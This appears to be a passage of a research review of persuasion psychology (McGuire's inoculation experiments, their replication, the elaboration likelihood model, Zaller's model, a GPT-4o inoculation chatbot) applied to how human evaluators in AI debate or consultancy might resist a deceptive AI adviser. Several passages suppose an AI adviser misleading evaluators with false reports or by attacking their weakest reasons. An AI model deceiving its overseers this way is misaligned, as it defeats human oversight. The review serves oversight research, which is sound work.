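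Kuhn's questions have no agreed answers, so her figures describe how people defend opinions in general, not what share of people with a correct belief could defend it. Shtulman's data on students come closer to measuring this, although the students answered in writing and nobody asked them to elaborate.

An evaluator often has to recognize a good argument rather than produce one, and recognizing one may be easier. Barchfeld and Sodian gave ready-made arguments about social problems to 170 Germans, most of them ninth graders and the rest about 22 years old. When participants chose the best of four arguments for a theory, more than 80% of the young adults preferred one that used evidence properly. When they graded each argument separately, only 49% of the university students consistently graded the valid arguments higher than the flawed ones.

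That gap may favor debate over consultancy, because judges in a debate can compare arguments. But the German study is only a loose parallel, because all four of its arguments supported the same theory.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often don't notice that their understanding is shallow until they have to use it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. They first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.

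Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, with each step causing the next. They then answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and finally rated their understanding again on the same scale. Someone might rate their understanding of a zipper 5 at first, realize they don't know what the slider does to the teeth, and lower the rating to 3.

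Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found this overestimation again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. They mainly tested whether feeling powerful increases it, and found only a small effect.

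Researchers still disagree about what causes the illusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together, since "How does this work?" can mean either. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one phenomenon can expose the illusion about an unrelated one, so people may be learning something about their understanding in general. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* mentions another possible cause, that people feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. An evaluator with a chatbot open could easily make that mistake.

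If evaluators share the illusion of understanding, developers can't find the ones with shallow beliefs by asking how well they understand a subject. Asking for an explanation first should give a more accurate rating, though a lower rating doesn't mean a weaker belief in the fact itself. A person who can't explain how a zipper works still believes it will close their jacket because they have seen it do so many times, but an evaluator who can't explain why a drug doesn't work has no such experience to support the belief.

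### Whether contrarians have better grounds

Tests of factual knowledge mostly suggest that contrarians know less than others, although practice in arguing should give them more to say and might help them resist an adviser. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) compared how strongly people opposed these foods with their self-rated understanding of them and their scores on questions about science and genetics. More extreme opponents scored lower and rated their own understanding higher. Among the most extreme, those who rated their understanding highest tended to score lowest, the reverse of the usual relationship.

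The researchers found similar results in representative samples from the United States, France and Germany, and in a study of attitudes to gene therapy. One objection is that people may oppose modified food on moral grounds, which a genetics test wouldn't capture. But according to the British Psychological Society's account of the research, 73% of respondents gave food safety or health as their reason, and the main results also held for this group alone.

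Light, Fernbach and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Overconfidence is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues*, extended the comparison to seven issues on which scientists largely agree, and to COVID-19 vaccines, masks and social distancing. PsyPost's *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest* (2022) reports that 3,249 American adults rated their own knowledge on a seven-point scale and answered 34 factual questions. Overall, the strongest opponents of the consensus scored lowest but rated their own knowledge highest. The COVID-19 results are especially relevant here because Rahman and colleagues sorted their judges partly by their views on vaccines and masks.

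Light and colleagues did not find this pattern for climate change, evolution or the big bang, however, and Fernbach and colleagues found no significant effect for climate change either. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* reports the opposite for global warming, where people who knew more were less likely to agree that humans cause it. People who knew more about genetically modified food were more likely to accept that it is safe, but so were those who merely thought they knew more, which fits poorly with the overconfident opponents that Fernbach and colleagues describe. Both findings could be true if overconfidence is concentrated among a small group of extreme opponents.

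Overconfidence may not be limited to contrarians. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* links it to extreme attitudes, which can include strong support for science as well as strong opposition. An evaluator who is sure that every scientific consensus is right may have no better grounds for that certainty than someone who is sure the experts are lying.

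A low score on a factual test also doesn't show that someone knows few arguments. A man who gets a question about genes wrong may still know a dozen objections to a particular vaccine trial that a chemistry teacher with a perfect score has never heard. Researchers would need to ask both people for the best arguments on each side of the specific claim, and for their replies to those arguments, to find out which person could withstand an adviser's arguments.

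Nicholas Light, the lead researcher of the 2022 study, suggests in Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds* that people who think they already know a lot may fail to learn what they don't know. But the surveys measured what people knew and thought they knew, and an adviser's argument might affect people quite differently from a lesson.

### Failing to explain a belief and giving it up

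People who can't state their reasons in an interview may still keep the belief when someone argues against it. Some have forgotten the evidence but remember that it once convinced them. Shtulman says it would be unreasonable to expect students to recite detailed evidence for X-rays years after learning it. Others may recognize a bad argument as soon as they hear it, even if they couldn't say what is wrong with it.

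Students' answers to Shtulman's question about what would change their minds suggest that the kind of attack matters too. In 39% of answers about scientific beliefs, students named a source and said they would change their minds if that source did. One would stop believing in X-rays "if a bunch of scientists got together and proved they didn't exist". An AI adviser might fail to persuade this student with an argument about the physics, but could succeed with a false report that physicists had abandoned the theory.

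In another 21% of answers, students insisted that nothing could change their mind, and 55% of students said so about at least one scientific item. These answers are weak evidence that the students would be hard to argue out of correct beliefs they could barely justify, because people who have never heard anyone argue against the existence of electrons have little basis for predicting how they would respond.

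Some of Kuhn's participants seemed hard to persuade for a different reason. Baron describes people who treated an opinion as a possession and thought nobody could tell them their own experience was wrong. Only 14% of the college group and 5% of the others believed that nobody can be certain but some positions have more merit than others, which is the view Kuhn thought makes argument worthwhile. The rest had less reason to weigh an opponent's case.

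At the end of the interview, Kuhn showed people evidence that couldn't help them decide between theories. One version told a single prisoner's or pupil's story without mentioning any cause. The other described a study of 25 prisoners or pupils, with no comparison group, in which different experts found support for three different causes. Most people said the evidence agreed with their own theory. An adviser would have trouble changing the mind of someone who interprets evidence this way.

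Baron also cites Kuhn's earlier research, which found that people often overlooked evidence that contradicted their theories, but some eventually changed their theory without acknowledging that the evidence had played any part. An evaluator who did this could give up a correct answer and sincerely deny that the adviser had persuaded them.

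## Experiments that attack beliefs nobody questions

Interviews can show that people have few reasons for a correct belief, but not whether they would give it up under attack. Around 1960, William McGuire began testing this directly by attacking cultural truisms, beliefs that people had hardly ever had to defend.

### McGuire's theory

People often protect their beliefs by avoiding objections instead of collecting reasons, which psychologists call selective exposure. Avoidance works especially well for truisms because there are few objections to avoid. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), McGuire argued that avoidance leaves people highly confident but highly vulnerable, since they have no answer when they finally encounter a strong objection.

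Mill had made a similar prediction about beliefs held without conviction. McGuire's students had plenty of conviction, but they had no practice in defending their beliefs and no motive to learn how, because they didn't think anyone could seriously challenge those beliefs. The woman checking the hydroxychloroquine claim also lacks practice, but her job gives her a motive.

McGuire compared people who hold beliefs nobody questions to a person raised in a germ-free environment, who seems healthy but has no resistance to a virus. A vaccine would protect this person better than vitamins and rest, because it exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it builds up defenses.

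In the analogy, vitamins stand for a supportive defense, which gives people arguments for a belief before anyone attacks it. The vaccine stands for a refutational defense, or inoculation, which shows people arguments against the belief together with replies. McGuire expected supportive defenses to do little for truisms. Someone who has never doubted that toothbrushing is good for them will pay little attention to a list of its benefits. An objection, even an answered one, may shock them into looking for reasons to support the belief.

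### Four health beliefs under attack

McGuire chose four beliefs that students accepted as truisms. Three were that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, brush their teeth after every meal if possible, and see a doctor at least once a year. The fourth was that penicillin had been, almost without exception, of great benefit to mankind.

He recruited 168 students from an introductory psychology course at the University of Illinois and told them they were helping develop a test of analytic thinking for choosing senior government staff. They had five minutes to read each message and underline the most important clause in every paragraph. This task hid the purpose of the experiment and made them read closely.

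The messages were about 600 words long. One attack on yearly check-ups argued that they would overload medical facilities and interfere with specialization among doctors. Another argued that they would encourage hypochondria and lead people with early symptoms to wait for their next appointment. Both opened by claiming that modern research was beginning to undermine the common view, and supported their arguments with what looked like facts.

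A refutational defense described one of these pairs of arguments and answered it in detail. McGuire could then attack the belief with the same pair or with the pair the student hadn't seen. A supportive defense gave two arguments for the belief, such as that check-ups catch illnesses early and reduce epidemics. Some students read the defense before the attack and others read it after.

Finally, the students rated their agreement with four statements about each belief on a scale from 1 (complete rejection) to 15 (complete acceptance). Supportive defenses answered no objections, so every attack after one used new arguments.

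| Defense | No attack | Attack with answered arguments, defense first | Attack with answered arguments, defense afterwards | Attack with new arguments, defense first | Attack with new arguments, defense afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | – | 9.94 | – |
| Supportive only | 13.48 | – | – | 10.54 | 10.42 |
| Refutational only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 12.31 | 9.96 | 9.62 |
| Supportive, then refutational | 12.40 | 11.68 | 12.18 | 11.30 | 11.81 |
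| Refutational, then supportive | 12.85 | 11.35 | 12.20 | 11.19 | 11.50 |

When students had no defense, a few minutes of reading an attack cut their average belief from 12.44 to 9.94. The supportive defense raised belief more than any other treatment, to 13.48, but students who read it and also read an attack ended near 10.5, which was not significantly better than having no defense. An employer who asked these students how strongly they believed before anyone argued with them would have picked those who had read the supportive defense as the most reliable. McGuire later called this the "paper tiger" effect.

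The refutational defense, by contrast, did not raise belief, but it protected students almost completely against the arguments it had answered, and their belief ended at about 12.2. Students who faced new arguments did about as badly as students with no defense, ending at 9.96 if they read the defense first and 9.62 if they read it afterwards.

The defenses helped against new arguments only when students received both, which kept belief between about 11.2 and 11.8. McGuire's explanation is that students learn from the refutation that their belief is open to attack, so they take the supportive arguments seriously. If so, neither message would be enough alone, because students need both a motive to defend their belief and reasons for holding it.

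The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. Students who read only a refutation averaged 11.30 if McGuire left their belief alone and 12.16 if he then attacked it with the same arguments. The attack is unlikely to have strengthened the belief, so the gap is probably chance, and some of these averages come from as few as 24 ratings. The main contrasts are larger and statistically significant. But McGuire also made four predictions about the order of the messages, such as that supportive arguments would work better after a refutation than before one, and none was confirmed.

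A drop on this scale also doesn't necessarily mean a harmful reversal. The midpoint is 8, so the average student still leaned toward the truism after the attack. An evaluator who only has to mark a claim true or false would give the same verdict at 10 as at 12. McGuire reported average strength of belief, which could fall by 2.5 points because everyone became a little less sure or because a minority changed their minds completely.

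### New arguments and the passage of time

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis had already weakened beliefs more in the first experiment of the series, also published in 1961. Vinson (1978) reports in *Resistance to Persuasion* that belief averaged 12.62 without an attack and 6.64 after one, which put the average student on the doubting side of the scale. Students who had read or written a supportive defense two days earlier averaged 7.39 after the attack. Those who had worked on a refutational defense averaged about 10.3, although the attack used the same arguments they had dealt with.

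This experiment also compared students who read finished refutations with students who received a one-sentence objection and had to write their own reply. After the attack, the readers averaged about 11.3 and the writers about 9.3. Writing gave students practice, but many may not have produced good replies. That would fit Kuhn's finding that only about a quarter of people could rebut an alternative to their own theory.

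The result is a problem for any plan to strengthen evaluators simply by making them argue. If people have few reasons for a belief, asking them to answer an objection on their own may use up their time without giving them anything to say. Still, the writers ended well above the students who had no defense at all, so even a poor reply seems to have helped.

An AI adviser can produce arguments that nobody has prepared for, so it matters more whether reading refutations of some arguments protects people against others. Papageorgis and McGuire tested this in a companion study, with a week between defense and attack. By Vinson's account, the attack alone reduced belief from 13.23 to 5.73. Students who had read refutations of arguments not used in the attack ended significantly higher, at 8.70, and resisted about as well as students who had read refutations of the arguments that were used. McGuire's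 later experiment found no such protection against new arguments.

McGuire thought the delay explained the difference, because a refutation makes people want better reasons for a truism, but they have never had to look for any and need time to find them. In the later experiment, the attack came within minutes. The two defenses together worked without a delay, which supports his explanation, since they supplied the reasons immediately.

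He tested the idea again in 1962 by varying the interval. As he had predicted, refutations gave more protection against new arguments after two days than they did immediately. Protection against the arguments already answered held up for two days but declined significantly by the end of a week. The small benefit of a supportive defense disappeared within two days.

But the companion study gives only weak evidence that students had found reasons of their own. Students who had read a refutation wrote slightly more replies to the attack when asked, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Their replies were also hardly any better. High school teachers with no training in judging arguments rated them 3.19 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.01 for replies by students who had read no defense.

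The refutations had a clearer effect on how believable the attack seemed. Students who had read no defense rated its claims 54 out of 70, while those who had read refutations of the same arguments rated them about 45. Refutations of different arguments also lowered the score significantly. Students may therefore have learned that arguments against this belief tend to be bad, without learning what was wrong with the ones in the attack. If so, they resemble Ben, who ignores an advocate's arguments, more than Cara, who finds their flaws.

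Vinson describes two further experiments that concern motive rather than knowledge. In 1962, McGuire and Papageorgis warned some students that an attack was coming. After the attack, belief averaged 11.67 among students who had been warned and 10.93 among those who had not. The whole benefit came from students who had read a supportive defense. Students ignored these supportive arguments unless they expected an attack.

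Anderson and McGuire found the reverse in 1965. When they first reassured students about a truism, a supportive defense protected it less, while refutational defenses worked as well as ever. Both results support McGuire's claim that people neglect arguments for a truism because they see no need for them. They also suggest that an evaluator who expects false arguments would get more from a supportive briefing than McGuire's students did.

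### A replication sixty years later

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with students at three Dutch universities. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which prevents choosing an analysis after seeing the results. They also improved on the original design by giving each student only one kind of defense. In 1961 a student could receive several, and one might have affected another.

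Fransen and colleagues first had to find truisms. They required an average belief of at least 13 out of 15 in a pilot test with 56 students, but the averages for McGuire's original statements ranged from 6.25 to 11.73. They kept his statement about penicillin anyway, widening it to antibiotics, so that they could use the original messages. They also added a modern statement, that investing in education is very important.

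People had been agreeing less strongly with the truisms for decades. Around 1961, about three-quarters of students gave McGuire's statements the highest possible rating. When Vinson tested the toothbrushing belief in 1978, only 20 of 80 ratings were at the maximum, and he concluded it was no longer a truism.

In the Dutch experiment, students read a refutational message, a supportive message or nothing, and then rated both beliefs. Two to seven days later, they read an attack of about 750 words on each belief and rated both again. Of the 1,331 students who started, 679 remained in the analysis.

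| Belief | Defense | Before the attack | After the attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both | None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |
| Average of both | Supportive | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Average of both | Refutational | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Antibiotics | None | 12.39 | 10.99 | 1.40 |
| Antibiotics | Supportive | 13.31 | 11.09 | 2.22 |
| Antibiotics | Refutational | 12.57 | 11.50 | 1.06 |
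| Education | None | 13.87 | 10.83 | 3.04 |
| Education | Supportive | 13.45 | 10.86 | 2.59 |
| Education | Refutational | 13.26 | 11.52 | 1.74 |

Averaged over both beliefs, the results match McGuire's. The refutational message reduced the damage by more than a third, and the supportive message didn't reduce it at all. Students who read the supportive message again started with the highest average belief and ended about where the students with no defense did.

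The replication partly failed for antibiotics. Belief fell by 1.06 points with a refutational message and by 1.40 with no defense, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fransen and colleagues suggest that students without any information found antibiotics harder to rate than education, and that messages more than 60 years old may no longer have been credible.

The final ratings are more consistent across the two topics than the drops. On both topics, refutational readers ended at about 11.5 and everyone else at about 11. The topics differ mainly in where the students with no defense started, which was 12.39 for antibiotics and 13.87 for education, so their drop was smaller for antibiotics. Nobody rated the beliefs before reading the defenses, so it is impossible to tell how much of each drop came from a change in the starting point. The benefit of inoculation over no defense is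 0.6 points when measured by final ratings, compared with 0.8 when measured by drops.

Another weakness is that Fransen and colleagues excluded 188 students who rated either belief below 10 after reading the defenses. A student whose belief collapsed on reading an objection, despite the accompanying reply, would have been excluded before the attack, and the refutational defense's failure would not have been counted. The three groups ended up similar in size (233, 234 and 212), so this probably didn't happen often.

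In a meta-analysis of many inoculation experiments, Banas and Rains (2010) found that inoculation had an advantage of roughly 0.4 standard deviations over no defense. This means that the average inoculated person resisted better than about two-thirds of people without a defense. The advantage was almost identical in the Dutch experiment. Inoculation's advantage over supportive defenses was larger in the Dutch experiment, at about 0.5 standard deviations, than in the meta-analysis, where it was only about 0.2.

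A possible reason, based on McGuire's theory, is that many later experiments used topics that people openly dispute. He had predicted that supportive arguments would work better on such topics because people already know they may need them. But the meta-analysis can't show whether this explanation is right, since only about half of its studies compared the two defenses. It also left out all of McGuire's own experiments because he reported too few statistics.

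### Rehearsing replies with a chatbot

A refutational message answers the objections its writer thought of, whether or not they trouble the reader. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, tried a chatbot that could adapt to each person. The chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, began by siding with a misconception, for example by suggesting that daily brushing damages tooth enamel. It then pressed the user to find evidence against the misconception and compose a reply.

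One participant answered that the damage depended on the toothpaste. The chatbot asked how to find out which toothpastes were abrasive, and the participant reported back that some whitening products can harm enamel. The chatbot praised the research and added that regular brushing was still important. When another participant asked for sources, the chatbot refused and explained that searching would strengthen their ability to counter misinformation.

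The experiment recruited 65 adults online, and the analysis included 61, nearly two-thirds of whom were not students. Each participant worked through four topics (exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature) and prepared differently for each: talking to the chatbot, writing their own refutations of four misconceptions, reading an essay supporting the correct belief, or doing nothing. They then read a persuasive attack that repeated the four misconceptions and misused citations to support them.

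Participants rated their certainty on a 15-point scale at the start, after the preparation and after the attack.

| Preparation | Change during preparation | Change after the attack | Change from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading a supportive essay | +0.29 | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing refutations | −0.34 | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Talking to the chatbot | +0.24 | −0.50 | −1.35 |

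The attack reduced certainty by only 0.5 points after a conversation with the chatbot, compared with 2.18 points with no preparation. The observed benefit was far larger than that of the Dutch refutational messages, but an overall test for any difference between the four conditions fell short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.09). Szabó and colleagues then compared the chatbot with each alternative separately and found a significant advantage only over no preparation.

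They also fitted a mixed model, which accounts for some people being easier to persuade and some topics being easier to attack. In this model, the attack lowered the scores of people with no preparation by 1.72 points. The chatbot reduced that drop by only 0.32 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.393). Reading a supportive essay reduced it by 0.45 points, which wasn't significant either.

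The averages in the table don't add up, which is another reason for caution. Chatbot users gained 0.24 points during the conversation and lost 0.50 after the attack, so they should have ended 0.26 points lower, but the reported loss is 1.35. For the supportive essay, the two steps imply a loss of 1.51, but the reported loss is 0.54. This is probably because Szabó and colleagues removed extreme scores before the analysis, so each average may leave out different people. If so, the chatbot's apparent success depends heavily on a few participants whose certainty collapsed. From start to finish, people who read the supportive essay lost the least.

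Even a clear success would have shown only that people can resist objections they have just rehearsed. That is the easiest kind of protection to provide, and McGuire's refutational defense provided it without conversation. To be more useful to an evaluator than that defense, the chatbot would need to help people resist objections it had never raised. A test of this should probably leave a few days between the conversation and the attack.

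Some participants' comments suggest that the method has drawbacks. One said they "did lose a little confidence" in their belief, and another found the chatbot unconvincing because it seemed to change its position. A preparation that begins by arguing for a falsehood can do harm if the person never manages a good reply. Participants who wrote refutations without the chatbot's help became slightly less certain before the attack began.

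### From truisms to evaluators' beliefs

McGuire warned against applying his results to controversial beliefs. The woman who rejects the claim about hydroxychloroquine holds a controversial belief, since she probably remembers people arguing about the drug. On his theory, she should be more willing than his students to study the reasons for her view, so a page on the randomized trials might protect her even if it included no objections.

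Pryor and Steinfatt's 1978 results partly support this. According to Vinson, they used McGuire's procedure to attack beliefs that students held weakly, moderately or strongly. Supportive arguments protected moderately held beliefs, as McGuire's reasoning suggests, but they also completely protected strongly held ones, which contradicted his earlier findings. Pryor's explanation was that these beliefs had stopped being truisms and students now knew arguments on both sides. If he was right, strong agreement on a survey can't show whether a belief is still a truism, and researchers would have to ask whether people have heard anyone attack it.

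Not all the beliefs in the 1961 experiments were correct. Doctors no longer recommend yearly chest X-rays for healthy people, and penicillin causes dangerous allergic reactions in some patients. A student who became less sure that everyone needs a yearly X-ray moved closer to present medical advice, although the message that persuaded them was propaganda. McGuire told the students afterwards that he had prepared the messages without regard for the evidence.

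These experiments don't show whether a defense improves discernment or only makes people harder to move, because every attack was meant to mislead and people never saw good arguments against a false belief. In a consultancy, an evaluator who had learned from McGuire's messages that attacks on common beliefs are usually wrong would reject some good arguments too.

The attack also took a different form. McGuire's students read a single fixed message, and he thought it risky to assume that they would respond the same way to friends or to an authority figure in the room. An AI adviser can ask an evaluator why she believes something and concentrate on her weakest reason. But she can also question the adviser and take longer than five minutes, and she knows that it may be trying to deceive her, whereas McGuire's students thought they were taking a reading test.

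Most of the participants were students, who may have less experience judging arguments than professional evaluators. The adults who took part online in the chatbot experiment were more varied, but their certainty also fell by about two points when they had no preparation. These attacks therefore don't work only on young people, although none of the experiments tested professional evaluators.

None of these experiments compared people by how many reasons they had for a belief beforehand. McGuire inferred that truisms are vulnerable because people lack practice in defending them, and he supported this by showing that some kinds of preparation help. This evidence is indirect, because preparation such as a refutation might also help someone who already had plenty of reasons.

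The experiments can't show whether contrarians resist persuasion better, because they used truisms, which so few people reject that there were hardly any contrarians to test. The closest thing to a contrarian group was the 188 Dutch students who doubted the value of antibiotics or education, but Fransen and colleagues didn't invite them back for the attack.

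## Experiments comparing people with more and less knowledge behind their views

McGuire's students all held their truisms in much the same shallow way. By the early 1990s, other psychologists were giving people arguments against a view they all held, but which some had reached after more thought than others. They did this mostly to test a theory of persuasion called the elaboration likelihood model.

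### The same opinion reached in two ways

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the early 1980s. Elaboration means careful thinking about the merits of a message. People who are willing and able to think carefully respond mainly to the quality of the arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route to persuasion. People who don't care about the topic, or can't follow it, rely more on peripheral cues such as the speaker's title. Most people respond to both arguments and cues to some degree.

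Both routes can lead to the same opinion. One student may support a new graduation exam after working through a good case for it, while another supports it only because a Princeton professor does. Wegener and colleagues (2004) explain in *Multiple Routes to Resisting Attitude Change* why the model predicts that the first student will be harder to talk out of her opinion. Thinking connects the opinion to other things she knows and cares about, which gives her replies to objections and a motive for making them.

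Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty tested this prediction in 1992 on people who differed in need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking. Everyone first read strong arguments from expert sources that a food additive was unsafe, and people high and low in need for cognition formed equally negative opinions of it. They then read weak arguments from a credible source that the additive was safe. Those high in need for cognition changed their opinions less.

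People who enjoy thinking may differ from others in many ways, so in an experiment published in 1995, Petty, Haugtvedt and two colleagues gave only some participants a reason to think, by making the topic personally relevant to them. A strong message from three experts again left both groups with equally extreme opinions, and a weak attack again changed the opinions of those who found the topic relevant less than it changed the others'.

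This comes close to the comparison needed for evaluators, although two people can report the same opinion with different degrees of confidence. A bigger problem is that the first message was strong and the second, which attacked it, was weak. People who read both carefully could have sided with the first because its arguments were better, even if their earlier thinking did nothing to protect their opinion.

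Haugtvedt and Wegener answered this objection in 1994 with two messages about building nuclear power plants, one for and one against, which readers in a pretest had found equally strong. Some participants read the case for the plants first, and others the case against. People who thought the plants might be built in their own or neighboring states gave more weight to whichever message they read first, while people who thought the plants would be far away gave more weight to the second. Those who thought the plants might be nearby also thought of more direct objections to the second message.

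Thinking hard therefore protected whichever opinion people formed first against an equally good attack. People who thought hard were more favorable to nuclear power if they read the case for it first and less favorable if they read the case against it first, so one of the two orders must have left them further from the truth. An evaluator who thinks carefully about an AI system's opening argument could become attached to it in the same way.

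People can also resist an argument without thinking about it. Haugtvedt and Wegener later varied who made the weak attack in an experiment on the graduation exam. Against a credible attacker, the careful thinkers resisted better, as before. When the attacker was a janitor at Michigan State University, both groups changed little. The less careful group presumably had no better replies than before and dismissed the janitor as readily as they had accepted the professor. An evaluator who distrusts chatbots could likewise resist a chatbot's arguments without having good replies to them, then give in when one cites a medical journal.

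Thoughtful opinions also tend to prevail when people have to agree. Shestowsky, Wegener and Fabrigar (1998) gave pairs of people different information about a civil court case, so that the partners began by disagreeing about the verdict. The joint decision followed the initial view of the partner higher in need for cognition more closely than the other partner's. That partner had thought harder about their information, but it wasn't necessarily better information. If evaluators settle disagreements by discussion, the more thoughtful one may win whether or not they are right.

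### What people can call to mind

Participants in most of these experiments got their reasons from the experimenter, shortly before the attack. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, instead measured the knowledge people already had. They gave 120 psychology students two minutes to list facts about preserving the environment and another two to list things they had done about it. In a 1995 review of such research, Wendy Wood, Nancy Rhodes and Michael Biek called the information people can recall this way "working knowledge". An evaluator facing an adviser's objection has roughly this knowledge available, and it may be much less than the evaluator would recognize on a multiple-choice test.

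One or two weeks later, each student read an interview with a biology graduate student who opposed preservation. Wood and colleagues had invented the interview and written four versions. The arguments were either strong, with evidence from sources like the *Wall Street Journal*, or weak, with support from sources like a friend's father on the board of a car company. They were also either long, at about 160 words each, or about half that length with essentially the same content.

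The students rated their opinions from 1 (very favorable to preservation) to 15 (very unfavorable). They averaged 2.2 at the start. The table shows their final ratings, averaged across the different versions.

| Facts and actions listed | After strong arguments | After weak arguments | After long arguments | After short arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
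| More than 6 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

More knowledgeable students changed their opinions less, but almost all of the difference came from the weak arguments. Strong arguments moved the most knowledgeable students to 4.0 and the least knowledgeable to 4.3, while weak arguments moved them to 2.8 and 5.0. The least knowledgeable students responded to the length of an argument instead of its quality. They ended 1.5 points further from their original view after long arguments than after short ones, though the extra words added almost nothing.

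When Wood and colleagues asked how valid the message was, these students rated the weak versions about four points lower than the strong ones on a 15-point scale, much as the most knowledgeable students did. Yet their views still moved toward the weak messages. An evaluator may therefore need knowledge to resist a weak argument as well as to recognize it.

The experiment was small, with only 8 to 14 students in each combination of knowledge and version. The overall test of whether argument strength affected the three groups differently narrowly missed significance. The equivalent test for length missed by more, although the specific comparisons that Wood and colleagues had planned came out as predicted. Even in the group that moved furthest, the average opinion weakened but stayed on the favorable side of the scale.

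The students also weren't assigned their knowledge. The number of actions they listed predicted resistance better than the number of facts did, which suggests that caring about the issue may explain the resistance. For example, a student who has spent several weekends clearing litter from a river may resist an argument about coal because she cares about the river, even if she has no better reply to the argument.

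People can also use knowledge to defend a bias. Biek, Wood and Chaiken (1996), in *Working Knowledge, Cognitive Processing, and Attitudes*, concluded that knowledgeable people tend to defend their existing view when they feel strongly about the issue, and to weigh a message more evenly when they don't. Fabrigar, Petty and colleagues found something similar when they gave people arguments against nuclear power. Distracted readers with little at stake tended to accept or reject the message based directly on their existing opinion. Undistracted readers with more at stake paid more attention to the quality of the arguments, but their existing opinion also had more influence on their thoughts as they read. Cara, the imaginary listener who rebuts arguments, could be biased by her existing opinion in the same way.

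### Why a little knowledge can be worse than none

In Wood's experiment, people who knew more changed their views less. The political scientist John Zaller described conditions under which people with a moderate amount of knowledge change their views most. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he treated persuasion as a two-step process in which a person must first receive a message (come across it and understand it) and then accept it. Zaller has since written that the book's key ideas, including this one, came from older studies, among them one by McGuire.

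*John Zaller's RAS Model*, a university course handout, sets out rules for when people receive a message and when they accept it. People who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. People resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Awareness therefore makes people more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept it if it conflicts with their leanings. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) explain in *The RAS Model* that reception also depends on how intense the message is.

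Suppose a campaign promotes a policy to 100 people at each of three levels of political awareness, all of them inclined to reject it. The number persuaded at each level is the number who receive the message multiplied by the share of those recipients who accept it.

| Awareness | Share who accept the message if they receive it | Receive a quiet campaign | Persuaded by it | Receive a loud campaign | Persuaded by it |
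|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20 | 12 | 90 | 54 |
| Middling | 50% | 60 | 30 | 96 | 48 |
| High | 10% | 90 | 9 | 100 | 10 |

A quiet campaign persuades moderately aware people more often than the least or most aware. The least aware would be easier to convince, but few of them hear it, while the most aware hear it and reject it. A loud campaign reaches nearly everyone, so it persuades the least aware most often. Some studies of real campaigns find the largest effects among the least aware voters, some find them among more aware voters, and others find little difference.

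An AI adviser talking to an evaluator resembles the loud campaign, because the evaluator can't miss the argument. All of Wood's students read the interview too, which may be why the least knowledgeable changed their views most. But receiving a message also means understanding it. Someone who knows nothing about drugs may not understand a technical argument, while the woman checking the hydroxychloroquine claim understands that doctors might have given the drug too late. She knows enough to follow the adviser's point but not to answer it, so on a difficult subject she could be easier to mislead than a complete beginner.

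Zaller's theory concerns whether a message fits a person's politics, not whether it is true. In his theory, the most politically aware citizens would reject a sound argument from the other side as reliably as a bad one.

### A belief with only the experts behind it

Most people who correctly believe that humans are warming the climate have never examined the evidence, but many know that scientists agree about it. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017) tested how well people hold on to their belief in this scientific agreement when someone contradicts it.

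The researchers first showed six misleading claims about climate science to a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. The most familiar and most convincing to them was the claim that scientists disagree. This claim came from a real petition, which says that more than 31,000 American scientists have signed a statement denying that there is evidence of catastrophic warming from carbon dioxide.

Then 2,167 people recruited online estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Some saw a pie chart showing that 97% do, some saw the petition without its source, and some saw the chart followed by the petition. Two more groups saw the chart, then a warning, then the petition. One group read a general warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest disagreement, with a reminder that there is virtually none. The other read a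 detailed warning, which added facts about this petition, such as that its signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% had a background in climate science.

| What people saw | Estimated agreement before (%) | Estimated agreement after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated word puzzle | 72.18 | 72.53 | +0.4 |
| The 97% chart | 70.58 | 90.30 | +19.7 |
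| The petition | 72.04 | 63.05 | −9.0 |
| The chart, then the petition | 73.48 | 72.99 | −0.5 |
| The chart, a general warning, then the petition | 73.29 | 79.76 | +6.5 |
| The chart, a detailed warning, then the petition | 71.23 | 83.94 | +12.7 |

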